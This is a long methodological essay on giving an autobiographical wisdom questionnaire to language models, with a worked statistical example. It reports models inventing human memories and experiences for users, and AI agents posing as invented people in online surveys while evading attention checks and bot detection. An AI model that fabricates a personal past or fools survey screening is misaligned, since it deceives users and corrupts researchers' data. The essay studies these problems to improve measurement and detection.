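The 40% figure has serious limits. It comes from one model, which Chen identifies only as "a reasoning model". Chen names several Qwen and Yi models, but for a different experiment, so the 40% can't be attributed to them. Chen also doesn't report the number of turns, so readers can't work out a margin of error. Chen chose the conversations because they invite a model to talk about itself, so 40% is a poor estimate for everyday use.

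Everyday questions seem to produce much less of this. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million replies to questions from Reddit forums about seven countries, using three models with downloadable weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B). Each model had a one-line prompt telling it to be a helpful assistant that answers the question directly. The researchers then used Llama-3.1-8B, which had written a third of the replies, to check all of them for nine human-like features, including claims of personal history.

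None of the nine features appeared in more than about 15% of any model's replies, and the variation was mostly in empathy, validation and emotion, so claims of personal history were probably rare. Two human checkers agreed with essentially all of the personal-history labels in a sample of 150 replies, but high agreement is expected when a feature is almost always absent.

People on these forums often answer from their own lives, so this result suggests that models don't always tell a story where a person would. But nobody in these exchanges had first shared an experience and asked for one back, as Chen's users did, and the prompt favored direct answers.

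Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked about the past more directly in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They wrote 120 basic prompts, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted them to eight situations, which gave 960 opening messages. A model playing the user then continued each conversation for five turns. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024. Three models, one of them the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labeled the replies for 13 kinds of human-like behavior, including claims of personal history. They counted a behavior as present if at least two of the three models detected it.

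All four models mostly showed warmth toward the user and often said "I". Personal history was not among the most common behaviors, even though some prompts asked for it directly. In the paper's sample conversation, though, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the model deals with uncomfortable situations. The model implies it has a past by recommending deep breaths, arriving early and stepping outside for a few minutes as things it has found helpful "for me", but it names no particular party. On the SWIS, a coder should note a claim like this but wait to see whether the model goes on to describe an event.

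For nine of the 14 human-like behaviors that Ibrahim and colleagues tracked, at least half of the first appearances came after the model's opening reply. A model that had shown one of these behaviors was also more likely to show another in its next reply. Event reconstruction in a recall-based measure is a series of follow-up questions, so a model might begin with a careful disclaimer and claim to have a sister by the fourth question. The tester should therefore code the whole session.

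### The diary experiment

Šekrst gave OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct the prompt "Write a diary entry as yourself, about today." The model described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with details such as walking by a river, waking to birdsong, or jogging through a park. Only one entry contained any AI vocabulary. The result already circulates as a statement about "AI", but it comes from the Allen Institute for AI's small open model, which has about one billion parameters.

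When the prompt asked instead for the diary of "a fictional AI", only 12 of 25 entries had AI content, and the rest still described a human day.

When Šekrst asked the same model "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 replies, typically with a stock phrase about being an AI language model. Someone who had seen only those replies might have expected its diary to be about answering questions. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's SWIS answers will be consistent with being an AI just because it says it is one in reply to a direct question.

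With 25 entries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99%, so chance is a smaller concern than the size of the model. Šekrst warns that we can't infer from this result what a leading assistant would write, because such assistants go through far more training after the initial stage, and adds that nobody has investigated the question. The experiment also capped each entry at 60 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), so it captured only the opening lines.

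A model might treat "write a diary entry" as a creative writing exercise, in which case the river walk is fiction and misleads nobody. That reading is less plausible for the SWIS, which asks respondents to report what they did.

### Deployed chatbots, and what developers ask of them

Consumer products have made similar claims. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) collected examples from news articles and social media. In one, Google's Gemini answers, "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how something tastes.) Gemini is claiming here that it eats and has a body, as well as an inner life. LaMDA, an earlier Google model, said, "I think I am human at my core."

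The same collection includes a reply from Meta AI that it is "just an AI", and the line "People get on my nerves sometimes" from an exchange between the chatbots ELIZA and PARRY. Those two date from the 1960s and 1970s and followed hand-written rules. Chatbots have therefore claimed human experiences for about as long as they have existed, although programmers wrote those claims into the early ones.

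These examples show that such replies occur in real products, but they give little evidence of how often, because people post replies like the pizza one and not the many dull ones before it. A single posted line also leaves out what the user had typed, so the user may have asked the chatbot to play a person.

Developers publish rules on how their models should present themselves, and these rules can change what a tester finds. Šekrst describes Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, as it stood in August 2026. In it, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the model has any form of consciousness, and asks the model to maintain that uncertainty instead of claiming or denying that it is conscious. OLMo was not trained with such an instruction, and its answers about consciousness contained almost no hedging.

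Such a rule about consciousness does not settle what a model should say about a childhood. One can be unsure whether a model has experiences and still be quite sure that it never had a mother in a working-class town. A general rule against deceiving users would seem to forbid inventing a mother, at least when the user has not asked for fiction. Since companies revise their rules, a tester should record the model version, the test date, and the version of the developer's rules then in force.

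### When the past belongs to someone else

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines a book of 366 daily entries about Renze's own life, which she had drafted mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. The models received a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day, but not the records of her life. An auditor then compared the central scene of each entry with her memoirs, talks and other documents. The record did not support the scene in 354 entries (96.7%).

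A scene marked "not supported" is not necessarily false, since some of these scenes may have happened without anyone writing them down. The record contradicted the scene on only 19 days. On 227 days, the entry put an unsupported scene in a real setting, such as a company where Renze had worked, and on another 108 the scene had no connection to the record. The auditor was a language model, but two other model raters, each checking 60 days, agreed with it on 95% and 98% of those days about whether the record supported the scene.

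This differs from a recall test in whose life the text describes. Renze has a past, so each scene was either true or false, and she could check it herself. She did so on a few points, and in one case confirmed facts about her education that the audit had flagged as wrong. When a model invents a quarrel with its sister, there is no real past to check it against. The 96.7% is therefore not the rate at which models invent their own memories, and it doesn't measure the same thing as Chen's 40%.

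The memoir does show how readily models supply a personal scene when asked for one. Renze reran 60 of the days with newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, using the same inputs. Neither produced a scene that her records supported. She then gave GPT-5.4 relevant excerpts from those records and told it to use only what they supported and to say when it did not know. That helped, but her records supported only 10 of the 60 scenes.

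Together with Chen's experiment, this suggests that a model can more easily follow an instruction to claim no past than an instruction to stay within a real one. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it is a reason not to assume that pasting in a record will stop a model from inventing details.

The audit's raters agreed well on whether a scene had support, but much less well on the four-way classification. One rater matched the original label on only 63% of days, and almost all of the disagreements involved the category for an invented scene in a real setting. The rules never defined "setting". Coding SWIS answers is likely to raise a similar problem with the finer categories. It would help to have two people code a sample, and to report separately how often they agree on the simplest question, whether the model presented an event as its own.

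### Why models invent a past

The first cause is the text that models learn from. In the first stage of training, most of that text is by people and about people, so "I" nearly always refers to someone with a body and a family. Šekrst tested Pythia-410M, a small model that had gone through only this stage, trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts were common. The speaker described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, many of which were answers to questions like "Are you conscious?", and on inspection all 62 were accidental. The model wrote as a person, for example someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

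Later training changes who "I" refers to. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's 383-billion-token training collection. In the example conversations used for the next stage of OLMo's training, it occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens. After that stage, the share of OLMo's continuations with a first-person description of itself as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%. Later training thus adds an AI speaker to the human one already learned, and the AI speaker seems weaker in kinds of writing that the example conversations did not cover, which may include diaries. Šekrst accepts that human diaries in the training text are enough to explain the river walks.

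The example conversations can contain human-sounding chatbots. *From Pixels to Personas* (2024) sampled 100 turns from each of several dialogue collections and used a classifier to find replies in which the chatbot sounded human. Such replies were common in PersonaChat and SODA, which contain casual conversation, and less common in HH-RLHF and ProsocialDialog, which developers use to make models more helpful or better behaved. The classifier found none in a collection built around official documents. Training on PersonaChat exposes a model to many more chatbots with hobbies and relatives, but these counts don't show how much of that a finished model retains.

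A second cause is that models tend to accept a prompt's assumptions. Šekrst's data show this with an assumption opposite to the one in the SWIS. OLMo denied having various mental states in 59% of its replies to plain questions, and in 92% when the prompt first described it as "a system with no inner life whatsoever". A model that accepts this premise may well also accept that it quarreled with a friend in March. Nobody has tested this directly, and a well-trained assistant might resist the premise of a quarrel because its training contains so many reminders that it is an AI.

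Assigned personas also raise the rate. Chen found a rate of 22% under the plain prompt and 39% in the main condition, which suggests that the character in the main prompt accounted for some of the invention but not all of it. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the instructions to a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to make one version behave in more human-like ways and another in fewer. The more human-like version showed significantly more behavior in every category they measured, including personal history.

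The evidence is thinnest on whether rewards in training make a model invent more or less. After training a model on example conversations, developers usually train it further on judgments about which of two replies is better. In OLMo, this step cut the share of replies to plain questions that claimed mental states from 25% to 12%, so it can suppress a model's claims about itself. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that such training explains their results, because developers discourage references to family and childhood while encouraging friendliness.

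The two aims can conflict. If a user describes a bereavement and asks whether the model has been through something similar, "me too" is the warm answer, but "no, I'm an AI" is the honest one. Chen interprets the invented pasts as attempts to deepen rapport, which fits with their appearing when users invited them. But that timing doesn't show which rewards produced them. A proper test would train copies of one model to be warmer or more candid and then count the invented pasts in each, which none of these studies did.

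### How the wording moves the rate

The two experiments that varied their prompts most usefully give these figures:

| Condition | Replies with a human past or human day |
|---|---|
| Chen: user shares an experience and invites one back | 39% |
| Chen: the same kind of material, plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| Chen: instruction that the model has no past | 1% |
| Chen: user leans on the model without inviting it to share | about 0% |
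| Šekrst: diary "as yourself" | 24 of 25 |
| Šekrst: diary "as a fictional AI" | 13 of 25 |

The rates can be compared only within each study, because the models differ and Chen counted turns while Šekrst counted diary entries. Even so, changing the wording of the prompt moved Chen's rate across almost the whole range from 0 to 40%. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) likewise found that five ways of prompting produced different kinds and amounts of human-like behavior. A claim such as "This model invents memories 22% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

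Small requests about format can change a model's answer. When Šekrst asked OLMo "Are you conscious?" and added that it should answer in one word without hedging, its denials fell from 23 of 25 to 15 of 25, though the added words gave no hint about which answer was right. Instructions like "reply with numbers only" or "do not add disclaimers" are common in automated questionnaires, and on the SWIS they would discourage a model from saying that no such conflict took place.

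The chat template, a less visible setting, uses hidden markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. When Šekrst removed the template, the finished model described itself as an AI in 5.2% of its continuations, down from 33.8%. Someone who runs an open model from a script and forgets the template could get far more human-sounding answers to the same test than an ordinary user would.

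A tester who publishes a SWIS score should therefore include the full prompt, with any standing instructions, and state whether it mentioned that the respondent is an AI. The report should also say whether the model could write freely or only give numbers, whether the template was in place, and how many runs fell into each of the five categories. Without these counts, readers can't tell whether an average score comes from hypothetical conflicts or from invented memories, such as one of a conflict with a sister, and they need to know that to interpret the score.

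Running the test under at least two wordings is also worthwhile, for example with and without a sentence telling the model it may reply that it has no such memory. Rudnev and colleagues gave their human respondents a similar option by paying them even if they could recall only one disagreement. If the true rate were 22%, 100 runs per wording would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, enough to distinguish it from both 1% and 39%.

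## What a score on an invented event can mean

The SWIS stem, "I did the following", refers to real conduct, so Dana's ratings are wrong if they don't match what she did in the holiday quarrel. If a model invents a quarrel with its sister, its ratings can be compared only with the story it made up.

The story is a weak check on the model's ratings because a short account settles only a few of the 21 items. If the narrator shouts her sister down from start to finish, a 5 for perspective-taking contradicts the story. But if the story doesn't mention whether she wondered how a stranger would see the scene, a 5 on that item adds a detail to the fiction rather than misreporting an event. The model can also remove a contradiction by rewriting the story instead of lowering the rating, whereas Dana, who is recalling a real quarrel, can change only her rating.

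The score therefore cannot be accurate or inaccurate as a report of what the model did. It could still be evidence of something else, but consistency among the answers does not show what. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models a questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, with items such as "Product recommendations make my shopping experience more enjoyable." The models had never shopped, but their answers still passed most of the standard statistical checks, such as whether answers to items about the same quality correlate.

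The researchers filled in the first answer at random, and the model then chose each later answer based on the earlier ones. The resulting patterns show that the models can predict which answers usually go together, which they could learn from text about other people's shopping. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) makes the same point about an AI agent that answers a survey about shampoo fluently and at length, although "it has never used" shampoo.

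### Four readings of the score

One possibility is that the score means nothing, because the model habitually ticks 4s and 5s whatever the story or the items. The SWIS alone can't rule this out, since agreement raises the score on every item. But it can be tested, because it implies that the ratings will stay the same when the conduct in the story changes. If they change in a sensible way, they carry some information, though not about the model's past.

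**The score shows knowledge of what wise conduct looks like.** A pattern in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) fits this reading. The researchers asked 35 physicians and psychologists and seven models to judge cases of conditions such as autism and ADHD, and to report their own intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 on humility and the experts 29.0. The models' scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2 against the experts' 8. The reported test statistic implies that the model scored higher in about 98% of all possible model-expert pairs.

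The study found no relationship between the models' humility scores and how consistently they decided the cases. With only seven models, it could easily have missed a moderate one, so this doesn't prove that the models' humility had no bearing on their decisions. But the scores were high and uniform, as one would expect if the models recognized the humble answer as the good one.

Even so, a high score is a poor measure of this knowledge. Someone who knows what wise conduct looks like can still score low by truthfully reporting that they lost their temper. A better measure is whether the model can invent both a wise and an unwise event on request and rate each accordingly.

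**The score describes a fictional character.** *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. A reader could rate David on several SWIS items, and some ratings would fit the story better than others, but they would not show that the model itself gives lukewarm references. If the narrator of an invented quarrel is a character in the same sense, a SWIS score describes only that narrator.

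Some researchers use invented stories to learn about the persona that tells them. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models play personas with known profiles, including anime characters and simulated counseling clients. The personas made up stories about ambiguous pictures, described inkblots and completed sentences, and a model then inferred their traits from the answers. When the researchers changed the prompt to make some answers more socially desirable, questionnaire scores shifted in a consistent direction, most strongly for suicidal thoughts. Answers to the storytelling and inkblot tasks did not shift consistently in one direction, but questionnaires were still slightly better at recovering ordinary personality traits.

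An invented story can therefore reveal something about a persona. But Wang and colleagues had assigned the persona, so they could check the inferred traits against its profile. A tester who gives the SWIS to a model without a persona has no such profile. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) applies a similar picture-story test to models. That test assumes that people's stories reflect their hidden emotions, desires and conflicts. Assuming the same of models would require separate evidence.

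The score may describe the assistant persona. This is the most useful reading if it is correct, because the score might then predict how the model treats users who disagree with it.

### The case for the assistant persona

Marks and colleagues give the best argument for this reading. In their account, a model first learns to write many kinds of characters because predicting human text requires it. Later training refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. If the tester assigns no other character, the "I" in a SWIS answer is presumably the Assistant. To write the quarrel, the model has to predict how the Assistant responds to being contradicted, much as it does when a user contradicts it.

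The score may still be meaningful even though the sister is imaginary. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised to deliver products in person and described its navy blue blazer and red tie. They suggest that such cases occur because the model sometimes simulates the Assistant as a literal human. If so, the invented quarrel in the kitchen could show the Assistant's usual character in a human setting.

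Some evidence also suggests that descriptions of an assistant are connected to the assistant's conduct inside a model. In one experiment described by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no examples of this. In other work, researchers found internal features that are active when people in a text are sycophantic or secretive. Strengthening these features made the Assistant behave the same way.

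These results make the reading plausible, but they show that changing a model's information or internal activity can change its conduct, whereas a SWIS score is useful only if one can infer conduct from a story the model has written. The "I" in the story may also not be the Assistant, since a prompt that resembles a writing exercise could bring out a human narrator instead. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains what assistants do.

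In the closest direct test, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about habits they have, such as adding disclaimers, and compared their answers with human ratings of their replies to users. The average correlation was only .09. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise found no consistent link between models' stable self-reported traits and their behavior. An account of an invented event might predict behavior better than a general self-description does. The format of the question matters, since in Contreras's study the models' rankings on general statements were unrelated to their rankings on choices in described scenarios. But nobody has shown that accounts of invented events predict behavior.

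To support reading the score as a measure of how the assistant behaves, a study would need scores from many models and independent ratings of how those models handle disagreements with users. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The score should also predict this behavior better than simpler measures do, such as the model's general ability or its answer to a direct question about how it handles disagreement. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model to be more or less willing to reconsider their opinions, then see whether the events they invent change to match.

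### Checks that tell the readings apart

A tester can run most of the following checks in an afternoon. Only the last requires a substantial study.

| Check | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Repeat the test in fresh sessions, and have the model rate each story several times | Identical ratings for very different stories suggest a habit of answering; ratings that follow the story suggest knowledge or a character |
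| Have one model rate another's event | If scores follow the story, they describe the character; if they follow the rater, they reflect how that model uses the scale |
| Ask for an event handled badly | No drop suggests a habit; a clear drop shows knowledge of what unwise conduct looks like |
| Have blind observers rate the same stories | Agreement from story to story suggests that the self-ratings describe the narrator |
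| Compare scores with conduct in live conversations | A correlation across models supports the assistant persona |

A high score can reflect both the model's knowledge of wisdom and the narrator's character, since writing a wise narrator requires some idea of what wisdom is. But if the narrator behaves badly and the model still gives her high ratings, the ratings reflect knowledge of which answers look good and don't describe the story.

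If a model's score doesn't drop on the bad-event prompt, the model might still understand unwise conduct but avoid attributing it to "I". Something similar may have happened in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), in which an AI agent filled in surveys as invented people. Whichever person it was playing, the agent never endorsed two items on a scale about wanting chaos, and Westwood suspects that safety training was partly responsible. To find out whether a model avoids unwise conduct only in the first person, the tester can ask it for the same kind of story about somebody else.

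If a model reproduces a known human result, for example by reporting more humility about disagreements in which it was wrong, that is weak evidence about what its score means. Westwood's agent could infer what a researcher hoped to find and produce data that confirmed it, and the published result may well be in the model's training data.

When models rate each other's stories, the wording has to stay constant. If model A's own story uses "I" and model B's story uses "the narrator", a difference in model A's ratings might come from the wording. Each model should therefore rate all the stories, including its own, in a new session, with every story written in the third person.

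The observers should not see the self-ratings or the model's name, and they need a "can't tell" option for the many items that a story leaves open. At least some observers should be human. For one quality that Contreras measured, roughly how well a model engages with and adapts to the user, self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by other models but at only .18 with human ratings. Using only models as observers would have made those self-reports look much more accurate than they seemed to people.

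In the live conversations, the user should be right in about half of the disagreements and wrong in the rest. Otherwise, a model that always gives in would look humble.

### A worked example with two models

The numbers in this example are invented. Model A and model B each take the SWIS in 20 fresh sessions and make up a new event each time. The tester then has the model rate each of its events five times, in separate sessions with the same story pasted in. This gives 100 scores per model. Model A averages 4.10 and model B averages 3.75, so A appears wiser by 0.35 points.

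The tester next splits the variance, a measure of how far scores spread around their average, by source:

| Source of differences in score | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two models | 0.03 | 7% |
| Between events invented by the same model | 0.36 | 84% |
| Between repeated ratings of the same event | 0.04 | 9% |

Most of the variation in scores comes from differences between the stories. In one, the narrator calmly settles a bill, while in another she hangs up on her brother. The models account for little of the variation. Each model's average is 0.175 from the overall average, so the variance between models is about 0.03.

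The large variation between events makes the difference in averages uncertain, because 20 stories may happen to include more calm narrators than another 20 would. The standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × (0.36/20 + 0.04/100)) ≈ 0.19

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.04 to 0.74, so the models might not differ at all. If we carelessly treated the 100 scores per model as independent observations, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.09 and the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.53, which would make model A look clearly better.

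More ratings of the same stories won't fix this. With a million ratings per story, the standard error would still be 0.19. To narrow the margin of error to 0.2 points either way, the tester needs about 80 stories per model with one rating each. Five ratings per story would reduce that only to about 74 stories, so nearly all the effort should go into new stories.

Suppose the tester collects enough stories and the gap of 0.35 remains. The next step is to have both models rate both sets:

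| | Model A's stories | Model B's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by model A | 4.10 | 3.78 |
| Ratings by model B | 4.07 | 3.75 |

A's stories score 0.32 higher than B's whichever model rates them, and the two models' ratings of the same stories differ by only 0.03. Almost the whole gap therefore comes from the stories.

The models do differ in how calm their stories are, but this may have little to do with wisdom. A may tend to write about friends splitting bills, and B about siblings fighting over an inheritance. To check, the tester can give both models the same 20 opening situations. If the gap in their scores then shrinks to 0.05, the choice of topic explained most of it, much as the choice of event explained the difference between Honduran men and women.

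A real model might also vary much less than these two. Li and colleagues found that changing a model's randomness settings did little to diversify its answers. If a model tells nearly the same story in all 20 sessions, the standard error will be tiny, but the tester has in effect sampled one event. The tester can catch this by reading the stories and counting how many are distinct.

### Invented events in human data

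A model's score is usually compared with human averages, which can also include invented events. Rudnev and colleagues removed 280 of 637 people from their English-language sample and 298 of 534 from their Spanish-language sample. Some Spanish-language respondents wrote "Very good" when asked where the disagreement took place.

The researchers attributed such answers to bots or to people who fill in surveys in bulk for money. "Very good" is clearly not a place, whoever wrote it, but it is hard to know how many of these answers came from each source. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman, a researcher, says that apparent bots are often people in other countries who know little English and want the payment.

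Screening of this kind worked because the programs that filled in surveys wrote badly. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that asking for an open-ended answer was until recently the best way to catch them. Fluent language models pass this screening, and removing the crude answers raises their share of the remaining sample. If 20 of the 637 English-language respondents had been fluent models, they would have made up 3% of the sample before the screening and almost 6% afterwards.

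Westwood's agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, answered each survey as an invented person with a given age, income, home state and other details. It kept a record of its earlier answers, made occasional typing errors and took a realistic amount of time to read. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

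The agent invented autobiographical details too. Playing an 88-year-old woman, it said it had three children and later said it spent no time at their sports events because they were grown up. Westwood did not ask it to recall a conflict, but event reconstruction also requires keeping a made-up life consistent from one question to the next.

That experiment shows only what is possible. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how often it happens, with quite different results. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study by the survey company Prolific. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The flagged answers probably came from older scripted bots, because they were generally poor.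 When the researchers had chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers examine its tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven survey platforms for AI agents and published their materials. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught AI agents but few of these people. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. These rates may include people who pasted in text or looked up answers, as well as AI agents.

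The most reliable test was based on how respondents typed, such as whether their rhythm was unnaturally even, rather than on the quality of their answers. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone would use it to make money. But Rudnev and colleagues paid $10 for three complete disagreements. At that price the agent could make a profit, although a longer survey would presumably cost more to run.

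These tests may also miss people who use a chatbot for only part of their answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. One response included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." Copying or pasting does not prove that a chatbot wrote the answer. Even if Dana used one, her SWIS ratings can still describe what she did if it only tidied up her account of the holiday quarrel, but not if it invented the quarrel.

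Contamination makes models look more like people, because a model is then compared partly with other models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that real people average 3.0 on the SWIS, the model averages 4.1, and 15% of the supposedly human responses come from models that also average 4.1. The "human" average rises to 3.165, and the gap falls from 1.1 points to 0.935. This is a drop of 15%, the same as the share of contaminated responses.

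Some human data are less likely than others to be affected by chatbots. The original SWIS samples predate ChatGPT, so fluent chatbots cannot have affected them, although participants could still have made up a quarrel. Rudnev and colleagues interviewed 2,567 people in Honduras face to face. For recent online data, a tester should find out which platform the researchers used, when they collected the answers, and whether they checked how respondents typed as well as what they wrote.

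## Replacing the memory with a hypothetical dilemma

To avoid invented memories, a tester can describe a hypothetical conflict and ask the model to reason about it. Psychologists were using hypothetical dilemmas to study wisdom long before the SWIS existed, so there are human results to compare with. But the SWIS uses a remembered conflict for good reasons, and a test without the memory may measure something else.

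### Three versions of one quarrel

Dana's quarrel over the holiday bill can become a hypothetical dilemma in three ways:

- **Someone else's problem.** "Dana and Priya rented a holiday house together. Priya arrived two days late and wants to pay less, but Dana has already paid the owner. What will happen next, and what should they do?"
- **"Imagine this happened to you."** The story is the same, but it begins "Imagine that you and a friend rented a holiday house together."
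- **An expected conflict.** The respondent thinks about a disagreement they are likely to have. For Dana, this could be next summer's trip. A language model will never rent a house, but a travel company might use one to manage a group's budget, and a member of the group might tell it to charge Priya the full amount without explaining why.

All three need a new stem, because "While this situation was unfolding, I did the following" makes no sense if nothing has unfolded. Changing it to "I would do the following" turns every item into a prediction about oneself, which a respondent can easily make flattering.

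Brienza and colleagues used a better stem when they studied reasoning about a political conflict. Respondents wrote down their thoughts about the conflict, then rated the 21 strategies according to what they had done while thinking and writing, so the ratings referred to something that had just happened. With a model, the written answer is still in the context window, so the tester can check the ratings against it. If a model writes four paragraphs of firm verdicts and then ticks 5 for "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect", the text is evidence against the rating.

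### Other people's problems are easier

People reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this pattern after the biblical king, who was famous for his good advice but handled his own affairs badly. In their first experiment, 104 University of Michigan students in romantic relationships spent a few minutes imagining a betrayal. A computer randomly assigned 51 of them to imagine that their own partner had admitted having sex with a close friend of theirs, and the other 53 to imagine the same thing happening to their best friend.

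The students then answered questions about four facets of wise reasoning, such as "How important is it for you to try to search for compromise?" Judges who didn't know which version a student had received measured how far the student expected change by counting the different outcomes the student listed. On the combined score, the friend group averaged 0.49 and the own-problem group −0.51, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. The version a student received accounted for 25% of the variation in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the friend group would have scored higher than about 83% of the own-problem group.

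Grossmann and Kross found the same pattern in a second experiment with 120 students, although the difference accounted for only 12% of the variation. They also told some students to think in the first person and others to use names and third-person pronouns, even for themselves. Students who thought about their own betrayal in the third person reasoned about as wisely as those who thought about a friend's. Using the third person made no significant difference when students thought about a friend's betrayal. A third experiment showed similar effects in people aged 20 to 40 and people aged 60 to 80.

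In the first two experiments, everyone imagined the betrayal rather than recalling a real one. The studies therefore compare reasoning about someone else's problem with reasoning about an imagined problem of one's own. This choice can change human scores a great deal, but the studies don't show whether people reason about an imagined problem of their own as they do about a remembered one. The size of the gap suggests that imagining oneself in the situation reproduces at least some of the effect of being involved. A partner's affair is much more upsetting than an unpaid bill, so everyday quarrels may produce a smaller gap.

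This gap can skew comparisons between models and people. If the model advises Dana and Priya while people reason about their own conflicts, the model could look unusually wise simply because its task was easier. The people should answer the same version as the model.

### Imagined choices and real ones

The best-known evidence against hypothetical dilemmas comes from research on moral choices. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it so that it kills one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether answers to such problems predict what people do. According to Bialek (2019), 208 participants first answered hypothetical trolley problems, then had to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive one. This choice was also hypothetical for some participants, while others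 believed it was real, though no mouse was shocked.

Participants were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse in the hypothetical version as in the real one. Their earlier answers to the trolley problems did not significantly predict their choice in the real version, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about it.

The failure to predict real choices is weaker evidence than it sounds. Evans (2019), a critique of the study, gives the relevant odds ratios, where 1 means no relation. A preference for saving the greater number predicted the hypothetical mouse choice with an odds ratio of 2.14, and the real one with an odds ratio of 1.35. Only the first was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two differ. Taking logarithms and working out the standard errors from the published test statistics gives:

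(0.76 − 0.30) / √(0.35² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.9

The two results are only 0.9 standard errors apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference in people's choices is better evidence that they act differently when they believe the consequences are real.

Even that difference doesn't transfer directly to wisdom tests. The mouse experiment measured what people chose, whereas wise reasoning concerns how they think, and the trolley answers did provide some evidence of that. Bostyn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, that hypothetical dilemmas measure something "closely related to real-life moral cognition". The SWIS also relies on a later report of real conduct rather than direct observation, so it falls somewhere between the hypothetical and real versions of the mouse experiment.

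Rudnev and colleagues give three reasons for preferring real events. One is that what people can do in principle differs from what they do under pressure, which they illustrate with the mouse study. They also argue that people in different cultures may understand the same described situation differently, and that giving everyone the same situation hides how much a person varies from one occasion to the next. Their 30 preliminary interviews in rural Honduras added a practical reason, because people had less trouble talking about events they had lived through than about imaginary ones, even though they were uncomfortable discussing disagreements.

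This practical reason doesn't apply to a language model, which can easily discuss strangers in a made-up story. But the gap between ability and conduct does, since a model that writes excellent advice for Dana may still handle an angry user badly.

### What carries over to a described conflict

Other evidence suggests that asking people about a conflict described to them still captures much of what the SWIS measures. In March 2014, just after the referendum in Crimea, Brienza and colleagues had 240 American adults take the SWIS about a conflict with a friend. The participants also read a summary of the conflict in Ukraine and wrote about how it might unfold, why, and what should be done. They then rated their own reasoning on the adapted scale described above. The Ukraine conflict was real, but as with a hypothetical dilemma, participants were reading about other people's problems.

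The two sets of self-ratings correlated at .44. In a different sample, ratings of two personal conflicts had correlated at only .29, so ratings of a described conflict seem to be at least as closely related to ratings of a personal one as ratings of a second personal conflict are. However, some of the .44 probably reflects habits such as agreeing with every item, which would raise both scores.

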